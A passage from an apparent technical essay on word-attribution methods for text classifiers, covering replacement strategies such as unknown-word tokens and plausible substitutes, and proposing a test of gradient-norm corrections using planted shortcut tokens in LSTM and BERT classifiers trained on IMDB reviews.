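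Another option is to train the original classifier to cope with missing words. Bastings and colleagues found that LIME usually worked better on BERT when it replaced words with the unknown-word token than with the mask token, and that erasing words was worse on average. They suggest the unknown-word token worked better because the classifier had seen it, but not the mask token, during fine-tuning.

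The user can also check what the classifier does when every word is missing. With no evidence for any class, it should give all classes roughly equal probabilities. Berman, Merritt and colleagues (2026), in *What You Read is What You Classify*, found that a classifier of DNA sequences that averaged its final vectors over all positions did not always do this. Zafar and colleagues' classifiers also average over positions. If a classifier rates a blank text as 90% negative, removing words from a positive review will eventually flip the label, whatever the words meant.

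A third remedy replaces a word with plausible alternatives instead of a gap. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, do this for words in a prompt. They compare the probability of the model's response given the full prompt with its average probability over all words that could stand in the same place, weighted by how likely each is in that context. For a classifier, the same idea gives

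effect of word j = log f(x) − log Σ q(w)·f(x with w in place of word j)

where f is now the probability of the predicted label, q(w) is the probability of word w in that context, and the sum runs over the vocabulary.

Suppose the classifier gives the Seagal review a 95% probability of being negative, and a language model expects three words in place of "poor" (the numbers are invented):

| Replacement | Probability in context | Probability of "negative" |
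|---|---|---|
| weak | 0.5 | 0.90 |
| simple | 0.2 | 0.70 |
| good | 0.3 | 0.40 |

The average is 0.71, so the effect of "poor" is log(0.95/0.71) ≈ 0.29. Every text in the calculation is one that somebody might write. The full sum would take one run per vocabulary word, but a few likely replacements should be enough.

This method fails to detect the influence of words that always appear together. After "Steven", a language model will nearly always put "Seagal" back, so the output hardly changes and "Seagal" gets a score near zero, however much the classifier relies on it. Sarpong and Commey describe two ways to replace a missing feature. The first ignores the remaining features and may produce unrealistic inputs, while the second chooses a replacement that fits them, which keeps the input on the manifold. The two agree only when the features are independent, so they differ for text, where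 words depend on each other.

### A proposed test of the corrections

The following protocol is a proposal that nobody appears to have run. It uses planted shortcuts so that we know the right answer without having to delete anything.

The main classifier should be an LSTM trained on IMDB, because the raw norm missed about half the tokens in two-token shortcuts there, so a correction has room to improve on it. BERT is a useful second case, mainly for checking whether a correction makes the results worse where the raw norm already works. All copies should use the same fixed word vectors, including those for the planted tokens, so that their gradient directions are comparable.

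Training 21 LSTMs from different starting weights on the same mixed data would let each network take a turn as the explained classifier, with the other 20 as its retrained copies. This would also show how much the results vary between runs, which Bastings and colleagues' figures can't. If a correction were only as good as the raw norm, it would beat the norm on at least 16 of the 21 networks about 1.3% of the time. That figure is a rough guide for the agreement score, because the 21 tests share many of the same copies.

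Before scoring anything, the tester should check that each network needs both tokens of a two-token shortcut. Texts with only one of the tokens should keep their original label.

The test then ranks the words of each planted text in five ways:

- **Raw norm:** the L2 norm of each word's gradient.
- **Projected norm:** the same norm after projection onto the directions that PCA finds in unpadded passages, for several numbers of directions.
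- **Agreement alone:** the average cosine with the 20 copies and no threshold, once with absolute values and once with signs.
- **Threshold alone:** the words below the norm threshold, ranked by their norm.
- **Both together:** Melamed and Caruana's published algorithm.

Two baselines help interpret each score. The first is a random order of the words. The second repeats all five rankings on untrained networks, which have the same word vectors but random weights. For BERT, both the encoder and the top layers need random weights, since the pretrained encoder alone may produce similar highlights.

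| Correction | Result in its favour | Result against it |
|---|---|---|
| Projected norm | Finds more planted tokens than the raw norm, and than projection onto the same number of random directions | Does no better than random directions, or changes nothing because PCA keeps nearly all of them |
| Agreement alone | Finds more tokens than the raw norm on two-token shortcuts, and does much worse on untrained networks | Loses to the raw norm, or does as well on untrained networks |
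| Threshold alone | Finds more tokens than the raw norm | Removes the planted tokens |
| Both together | Finds more tokens than agreement alone | Does no better than agreement alone, so the threshold is unnecessary |

PCA may discard the direction that decides the label, because the planted token adds so little variance. Planted texts make up a sixth of the training data, and each single token is placed at a random position in a review of about 200 words, so any one position holds a planted token in fewer than one text in a thousand. If the projected norm misses the shortcut, the tester should check how much of the planted token's vector the projection keeps.

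The threshold is most likely to fail on single-token shortcuts. On IMDB, the raw norm ranked the planted token first in 99% of texts for BERT and nearly all texts for the LSTM. A relative threshold always removes the word with the longest gradient, so it would discard the planted token in all of those texts. Precision could then be at most about 0.01 for BERT and close to zero for the LSTM, even if every copy agrees on the token.

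No absolute threshold can improve the result when the raw norm ranks a single-token shortcut first. If the planted token's norm is above the threshold, the algorithm discards the right answer. If it is below, all the other norms are below the threshold too, so the algorithm keeps every word and leaves the result unchanged.

Melamed and Caruana could object that an artificial token such as #0 has an unnaturally large gradient, making this an unfair test of the threshold. Planting actors' names instead, as Eshuijs and colleagues did, would answer this objection. If the threshold removes a name that demonstrably changes the label, it removes a word the classifier uses.

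Rare names would also test whether the agreement score reflects the classifier being explained or only what the copies have in common. If a name appears in 0.1% of the training texts, some of the 21 networks will probably rely on it more than others. The tester can measure this reliance in each network by swapping the name for a random one and recording how much the output changes. A faithful score should be higher in the networks that rely more on the name. If the agreement score is about the same in all of them, it reflects the training data more than the classifier being explained.

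A method that finds planted shortcuts may still explain ordinary reviews poorly, because many words in them each contribute a little. To compare two methods on ordinary reviews, the tester can replace each word that only one method highlights with ten plausible alternatives and record the average change in the classifier's output. For the Seagal review, two non-overlapping lists of ten words would require 201 runs of the classifier, including one on the original text. If replacing "poor" and "impossible" changes the output more than replacing the words with the largest gradient norms, the correction has found words that matter more to this classifier. A smaller change would mean that the correction made the explanation worse.
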